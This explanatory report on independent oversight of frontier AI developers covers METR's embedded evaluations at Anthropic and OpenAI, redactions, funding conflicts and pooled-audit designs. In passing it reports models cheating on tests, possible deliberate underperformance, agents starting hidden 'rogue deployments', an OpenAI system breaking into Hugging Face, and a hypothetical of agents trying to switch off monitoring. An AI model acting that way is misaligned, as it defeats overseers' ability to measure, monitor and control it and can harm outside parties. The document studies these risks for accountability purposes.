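The AI Now Institute questions whether a company's legal form makes much difference. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the institute, compared Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust meant to protect its mission. Lévesque found that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission, mainly because building AI takes so much capital. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion.

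If Lévesque is right, the campaign over OpenAI's structure achieved less than it seemed to. But three companies are too few to show that structure has no effect. The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025 also include a veto over releases, which an ordinary corporation's board would not face.

Nonprofits have pressed the government too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful AI models before release. The White House showed the result to a few technology companies in August but did not publish it. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked for its release in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the effort with CDT. The signatories included Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had already sued for the document under the Freedom of Information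 Act, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

The signatories argued that a secret system would favour the biggest developers over small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both fund CDT, so the letter is some evidence that CDT still takes positions that may be inconvenient for them.

### The case against these groups

OpenAI has suggested that some of its critics are helping a rival. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, it accused Musk, who owned xAI, of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation" (OpenAI, 2025). Critics answered that OpenAI was confusing Musk's interests with those of independent civic groups, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum.

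The suspicion has some basis. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven experts who grade OpenAI for the institute's index. Early in 2026, the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, so it grades companies while lobbying for laws to control them.

But the experts gave Musk's xAI an F and ranked OpenAI second, which is hard to explain if they were working for Musk. The restructuring campaign also didn't depend on trust in the campaigners. Jennings hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, and still insisted on most of the protections for safety decisions that the letter's signatories had wanted.

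Sceptics also think these groups exaggerate the danger. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. If he is right, halting development would delay useful products and medical research for nothing. The plaintiffs in San Francisco can reply that the companies' own leaders disagree with him. But an executive's guess of one in four is weak evidence, and executives may want their products to sound powerful. The break-ins are better evidence because they show that developers don't fully control what they release, but they don't show that the result could be a catastrophe.

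OpenAI's more practical objection is that rules should cover the whole industry and not one company. The retreat from the pause pledges supports this, since developers say they can't stop while their competitors continue. The San Francisco plaintiffs partly answered the objection by suing five companies at once, but they left out the Chinese developers.

Some of these disputes are about facts that outsiders can't check. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's safety plan, but the evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods came from tests that OpenAI had designed and run itself.

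## 2022 to 2026: evaluators working inside AI companies

A few third-party evaluators see the kind of internal tests that The Midas Project couldn't check. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI developer's models or review its safety practices, usually at the developer's invitation. In 2026 some began sending staff to work inside the companies, with access close to an employee's.

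The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that started as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested an early version to see whether it could copy itself and acquire money or computing power without human help. The team never got to test the released version. METR later said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and its staff warned people not to assume that it had official oversight of the companies.

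In these early evaluations, the developer gave the evaluator access to a model for a short time, and the evaluator set it tasks. The developer then described some of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that explains how the company tested it. Such results prove little if the model deliberately underperforms, so when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it also used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review found many instances of cheating but suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

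Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, leaving about 166 run by others. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different companies' cards, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Their funding came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

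A quick benchmark and a month of expert testing count equally, so the count can't show how much of the important evidence came from inside the companies. It also includes only the funding that evaluators and donors disclose. But the concentration of funding exposes evaluators to the same risk that the watchdogs sharing donors in Humanity AI face.

### From single models to whole companies

In 2025 Anthropic began writing risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asked METR to review them. Anthropic shared the draft of its summer 2025 pilot report both with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low.

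METR was more critical of a later report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

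By then METR had a broader plan, announced the previous November, to assess each company as a whole (METR, 2025). A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a test before release misses that internal use. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning text, and told METR how it used and monitored AI.

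METR investigated whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to the company's security measures.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR needed their approval to use their confidential information, and it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out.

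METR was frank about its concessions to the companies. It needs good relations with them, so it contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite the kind of comparisons between companies that Gender Shades had relied on.

### The Hugging Face incident and the September pledges

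In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published its findings in August. This was more like an accident investigation than an exam. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, says in the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR published its methods but not the exact prompts it used. Cotra thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the incident about as well as the investigators could.

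On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He also promised "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

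Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Associated Press reported only that he supported the idea (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

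The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work, including that developers rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces embedded evaluation to the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations, who in the United States work for the government. At least one Forum member, CDT, takes funding from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

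### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

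OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, and METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. The fourth, Transluce, is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its evaluators |
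|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests | What OpenAI considers each project to need, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| Scope | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Agreed questions; METR's first is about a single training run |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | A first phase; Apollo's team of six stays four months |
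| Payment | METR takes no money but uses Anthropic's models free | METR takes no money; OpenAI supplies Apollo with computing power and tools |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may say so and say whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

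Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but thought the terms fell short of employee-level access. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. METR can choose what to look for in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) so far, but it can't choose to examine a different run that it finds more worrying.

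Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it also restricts what Apollo can publish about staff concerns, and hearing those concerns is one of the best reasons to work inside a company.

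Goodfire's role is the furthest from a watchdog's. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

Both arrangements are voluntary, so in practice either company can end its own by withdrawing access or declining to renew. An evaluator can leave too, but it would lose its evidence, while the company could go on building models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this objection to Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

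### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

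The team wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. If each model speeds up work on the next one, people have less and less time to notice problems.

METR started with an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmark tests, and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded from this and the other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

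METR also found that Anthropic's public account differed from its private one. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to Chan and Huamani, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

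Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed that threshold. The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is small, but it affects how a reader judges Anthropic's safety policy. An outsider with only the public report could not have compared it with the private one.

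### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, and METR used its right to say so. In the study, Anthropic describes the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

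Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the study harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

That is a respectable reason, because publishing a guide to speeding up AI progress would be foolish if progress is already dangerously fast. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which purpose each one served. Readers of METR's study are in much the same position as the judge in the NSO case, who also lacked details that a company had good reason to keep secret.

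Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Developers could then copy one another's safety methods, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate. Outsiders could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Publishing how a company monitors its agents would serve all three purposes without speeding up its competitors much. Evidence about the pace of research is harder to publish safely, because the facts that show the danger may also help other companies move faster.

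Anthropic also limited the study by dropping one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Without this check, METR could not verify whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched its concern about safety.

### Is METR independent?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, most of whom did other work, while Anthropic employed thousands.

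Bak-Coleman objects that staff move freely between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. During the November study, a member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

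Gyges's argument about donors concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety. Its main donors invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly ended its dependence on Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

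Anthropic's records confirm part of the claim about shares. In May 2021, the company announced a $124 million investment round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It listed Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt and his wife founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money. At least two of METR's funding sources therefore trace back to early investors in Anthropic. The announcement doesn't show what they own now, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles.

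METR responds to such criticism mainly by pointing to its funding rules. It takes no funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones or donations made at their direction. Its many donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, AI companies give it large amounts of free access to their AI, which it uses for more than evaluations. Gyges estimates that this access would be worth many millions of dollars if METR could sell it.

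Under METR's conflict policy, staff are supposed to imagine publishing every conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole field by asking how people would feel about inspectors of BP and Shell funded by charities tied to the oil industry, and most people would probably trust such inspectors less.

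But METR's reports don't read like the work of an evaluator protecting its donors' shares. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November it said the company had understated its own acceleration, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. (Investors may have liked the news of faster progress, but no company wants to hear at such a moment that its public report was misleadingly low.)

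METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger problem than its donors. It admitted that its need for good relations had affected the pilot, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Refusing the companies' money removes the incentive that distorted the environmental audits, but METR still needs companies to invite it back. Proposals to license evaluators or pay them from pooled fees are meant to remove that dependence.

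### What the companies have changed

The clearest change so far is to OpenAI's security. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. The evidence that the evaluators caused these fixes is strong, since OpenAI says it repaired what they found. But OpenAI had good reason to want the flaws found, as Apple did when Citizen Lab reported the attack on Ahmed Mansoor's phone. METR also found several new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at Anthropic.

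Anthropic has given up some control over publication. It could have vetoed METR's review of another part of its August risk report, but it didn't, and it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It has no such veto under the October arrangement. METR had been pressing for more editorial independence, so there is moderate evidence that it helped bring about this change. The summer's incidents probably mattered too.

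METR's reviews may also have improved Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to change the public version to resemble the March one. It expected similar changes after it criticised the staff survey. This is weak evidence that METR influenced the published reports, because it comes only from METR and describes what METR expected Anthropic to do.

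Before announcing any embedded teams, OpenAI and Anthropic took the more expensive step of slowing some of their training to improve safety. Cotra noted that both had reported this by late September, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Even so, METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

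## Who should pay, choose and publish: designs for independent oversight of AI developers

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, much as AI developers now choose who examines their models. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial provides unusually strong evidence of cause and effect because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. Raji and colleagues drew on it in their comparison of audits across industries.

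The trial covered 473 factories over two years. In 240 of them auditing went on as before. The other 233 had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

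Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator.

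The researchers made these changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pool alone. Without repeat measurements, a fixed fee might have made auditors careless instead of honest.

The finding about payment probably applies to AI better than the repeat measurements do. Gujarat's limits were numerical, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney again. AI developers have no agreed numerical limit to meet, and their models change every few months. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, so factory owners had a reason to care what the auditor wrote. Pooled payment would change little for METR, which already refuses developers' money, but it would probably do more to improve reports by commercial firms that developers hire.

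### How other fields pay their inspectors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors who trusted the ratings lost heavily when house prices fell. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each security. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. TRUSTe's privacy seal had the same weakness as the credit ratings, because the websites TRUSTe certified paid it.

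After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the SEC, to inspect the work of the auditors who check listed companies' accounts. Those companies must fund the board, so they can't punish it by withholding money. Supporters of pooled funding for AI oversight often cite the PCAOB, but its fees pay only for checking the auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The board's inspection plans have also leaked. KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, partly through people it had hired from the board, and paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

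The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee of scientists oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results, and the sponsors control neither. The arrangement held up when industry disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles to early deaths. The institute had other scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they broadly confirmed the finding. But the institute only produces evidence, and it needs both sponsors to keep paying.

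Clothing brands fund factory inspections through the International Accord, which grew out of an agreement in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Brands pay on a sliding scale. Signing is voluntary, and Walmart and Gap set up a rival scheme instead. A brand that signs makes a binding contract with trade unions, which can take the brand to arbitration. In 2018 one brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case.

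Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up. Meta funds it through a trust that it can't revoke, starting with $130 million. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees have to agree before anyone ends one early. This protects a member who displeases Meta, but the board itself is less well protected because the trust will run out of money unless Meta keeps adding to it, as it agreed to do in May 2026.

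### Laws, bills and promises on AI

Several American states have passed laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set requirements. California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets a state agency designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, set up a pilot with up to five IVOs. The pilot is also voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it.

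Illinois went further in July with SB 315. From 2028 a large AI developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the law's safety rules (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Since the developer hires the auditor, financial independence presumably means having no interest in the company beyond the fee. If so, the law bars auditors who own shares in the developer but allows those who hope to be hired again the next year.

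Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed national rules in the FRONTIER Act. The bill addresses a weakness in California's SB 53, under which a developer writes its own safety plan and only has to follow it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, an auditor would certify that a developer follows its plan, while a licensed IVO would judge whether the plan is good enough. The IVO would assess only very large developers, every six months. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, puts the revenue threshold for these developers at $5 billion and lists fines of up to $10 million for defying a Commerce Department emergency order to suspend a dangerous model.

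The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless they search properly and find nobody suitable, or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Each developer finds its own evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but from August 2026 developers that break the Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

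In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, which is the nearest deadline, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A developer that picks and pays its own auditor under this accord will be in the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old system.

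### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan in September. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Under his July proposal, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

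The new body would set standards for tests and for reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are undecided, so the comparison with FINRA somewhat overstates its authority. Almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA, which can fine or expel it, and the SEC supervises FINRA.

The three companies had also wanted federal oversight for their body. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. 李 adds that the working group has discussed Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, as a possible scientific adviser, though the group hadn't yet approached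 everyone on its list. If she accepted, she would be advising a body that certifies METR's competitors, and perhaps METR itself.

The last proposal in the table is a grading system for audits from AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who picks and pays the auditor | If a developer refuses an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | A company that wants a check | Nothing |
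| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot | A company that wants a check | It loses a possible advantage in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | The developer | It breaks the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The developer brings in its compliance auditor; the Commerce Department licenses IVOs | It would break the law |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary | The developer | It must comply with the AI Act some other way |
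| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | The developer | Nothing |
| Standards Authority | Planned | Undecided; it would certify auditors | Undecided |
| AVERI's levels | Proposal | The developer, until there is a better arrangement | Nothing |

No law passed so far seems to assign auditors to developers or pay the auditors from a shared fund, although the strongest evidence favours doing both.

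### What an auditor may see and publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's four levels of assurance, which show how much an audit can prove. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor tests particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

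Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a company divides its computing power, the check Anthropic dropped from METR's autumn study. They also want findings to expire automatically once the facts behind them change. A few of the many contributors to their report work at METR and Apollo Research, so it partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

Kalkar and colleagues concentrate on what happens when a company says no. An IVO would write down in advance what it needed to see and why, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If information was still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and this would count as a proper result. A company therefore couldn't earn a pass by withholding documents. (The EU's Digital Services Act handles researchers' requests to social networks in a similar way.)

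Under their plan, the company and the body that oversees IVOs would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to fix something. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, what it concluded and what it couldn't check. That might be less than METR publishes now, but somebody besides the evaluator and the company would see the unredacted evidence, which didn't happen with METR's study of Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues would give the public more by having evaluators inside companies publish detailed reports at least every three months, with a narrow redaction right. They also want these evaluators to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and eventually to the government.

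The British government also lacks such powers. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's rules on AI, including no legal power to demand access to models and no independent checks on companies' safety claims.

### A pooled fund in figures

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They calculated that a leading company would owe about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The example below applies their rate to invented companies and adds random assignment of assessors, as in Gujarat, and the reserve for repeat tests that Kalkar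 and colleagues recommend.

Suppose four developers spend $60 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion a year. They owe the fund $30 million, $15 million, $4 million and $1 million, for a total of $50 million. The fund spends $36 million on twelve audits at $3 million each, sets aside $9 million for repeat tests and accidents, and spends $5 million on administration. For each audit, it draws lots among those of the six licensed auditors who have the right skills and no conflict of interest, so auditors average two audits a year. After the auditors report, the fund picks three of the twelve audits at random and pays a second team $1.5 million to repeat each one.

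Suppose an auditor called Pellworth discovers that the largest developer's monitoring software misses a third of AI agents' attempts to switch it off. If the developer had hired Pellworth directly, the contract might bring in $1 million of profit a year. An honest report might create a 50% chance of losing the next five years of that work, which would cost Pellworth $2.5 million on average.

With the fund, the developer can't drop Pellworth, so an honest report costs Pellworth nothing. If Pellworth hides a fault, there is a one-in-four chance that a second team will repeat the test. If that team would find the fault four times out of five, Pellworth has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed. Losing its licence would cost it $5 million, or five years of profit, so hiding the fault costs it $1 million on average.

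Repeat tests also create a problem that hardly arises with chimneys. Suppose two competent teams who test the same AI system honestly still disagree one time in ten. Each honest audit then has a 2.5 per cent chance of being repeated and contradicted. Over ten audits, or five years' work, an honest auditor has a 22 per cent chance of at least one such contradiction. So the fund couldn't fairly take away a licence after a single mismatch. It would have to look for a pattern or bring in a third team, which costs more and weakens the deterrent.

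The largest developer provides 60 per cent of the money. If the scheme were voluntary and that developer left after Pellworth's report, the fund would be left with $20 million. After running costs, this would pay for five audits and no repeat tests. A pool with one dominant payer therefore needs a law that makes payment compulsory, as the PCAOB has.

### Objections and replies

There may be too few qualified evaluators. METR is small, and strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude some of the best evaluators because of their ties to developers. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their close family own shares in it. They would also spend part of the fund on training and license each IVO only for the work it can do, but these two measures would take years to produce many new evaluators, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. In the meantime, a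 shortage would favour large consulting firms, which can hire quickly but have less experience with AI models.

Methods for evaluating AI are also immature. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that models soon score so well on a benchmark that it can't distinguish between them, and that a certificate goes out of date when a model changes. They would therefore certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring rather than one model on one date. That is sensible but not enough, because Facebook's privacy programme went through outside audits of this sort while Cambridge Analytica was obtaining users' data. An auditor who examines procedures should also try to get past them, as METR did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring.

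Developers have reason to worry that oversight will expose their secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. One way to reduce the risk is to have evaluators work in the company's offices, which Charnock and colleagues argue is safer than remote access because sensitive material needn't leave the building. Nguyen and colleagues would also sort findings in advance into public ratings, confidential results for the developer and classified details. A company could still claim secrecy to avoid scrutiny, so somebody independent has to be able to overrule it.

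Companies might also capture the body that oversees them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them, but the fear is reasonable, since large companies can more easily afford expensive tests. Nguyen and colleagues reply that AI companies should fund shared testing equipment but never the writing of standards, and that public-interest organisations such as RAND and CDT should run the evaluations. However, several of the developers donate to CDT.

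An evaluator paid by a neutral fund may still depend on others for its equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. African teams that designed the tests but didn't control the computers, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. An American evaluator that runs its tests on free credits from a developer has a milder version of the same problem.

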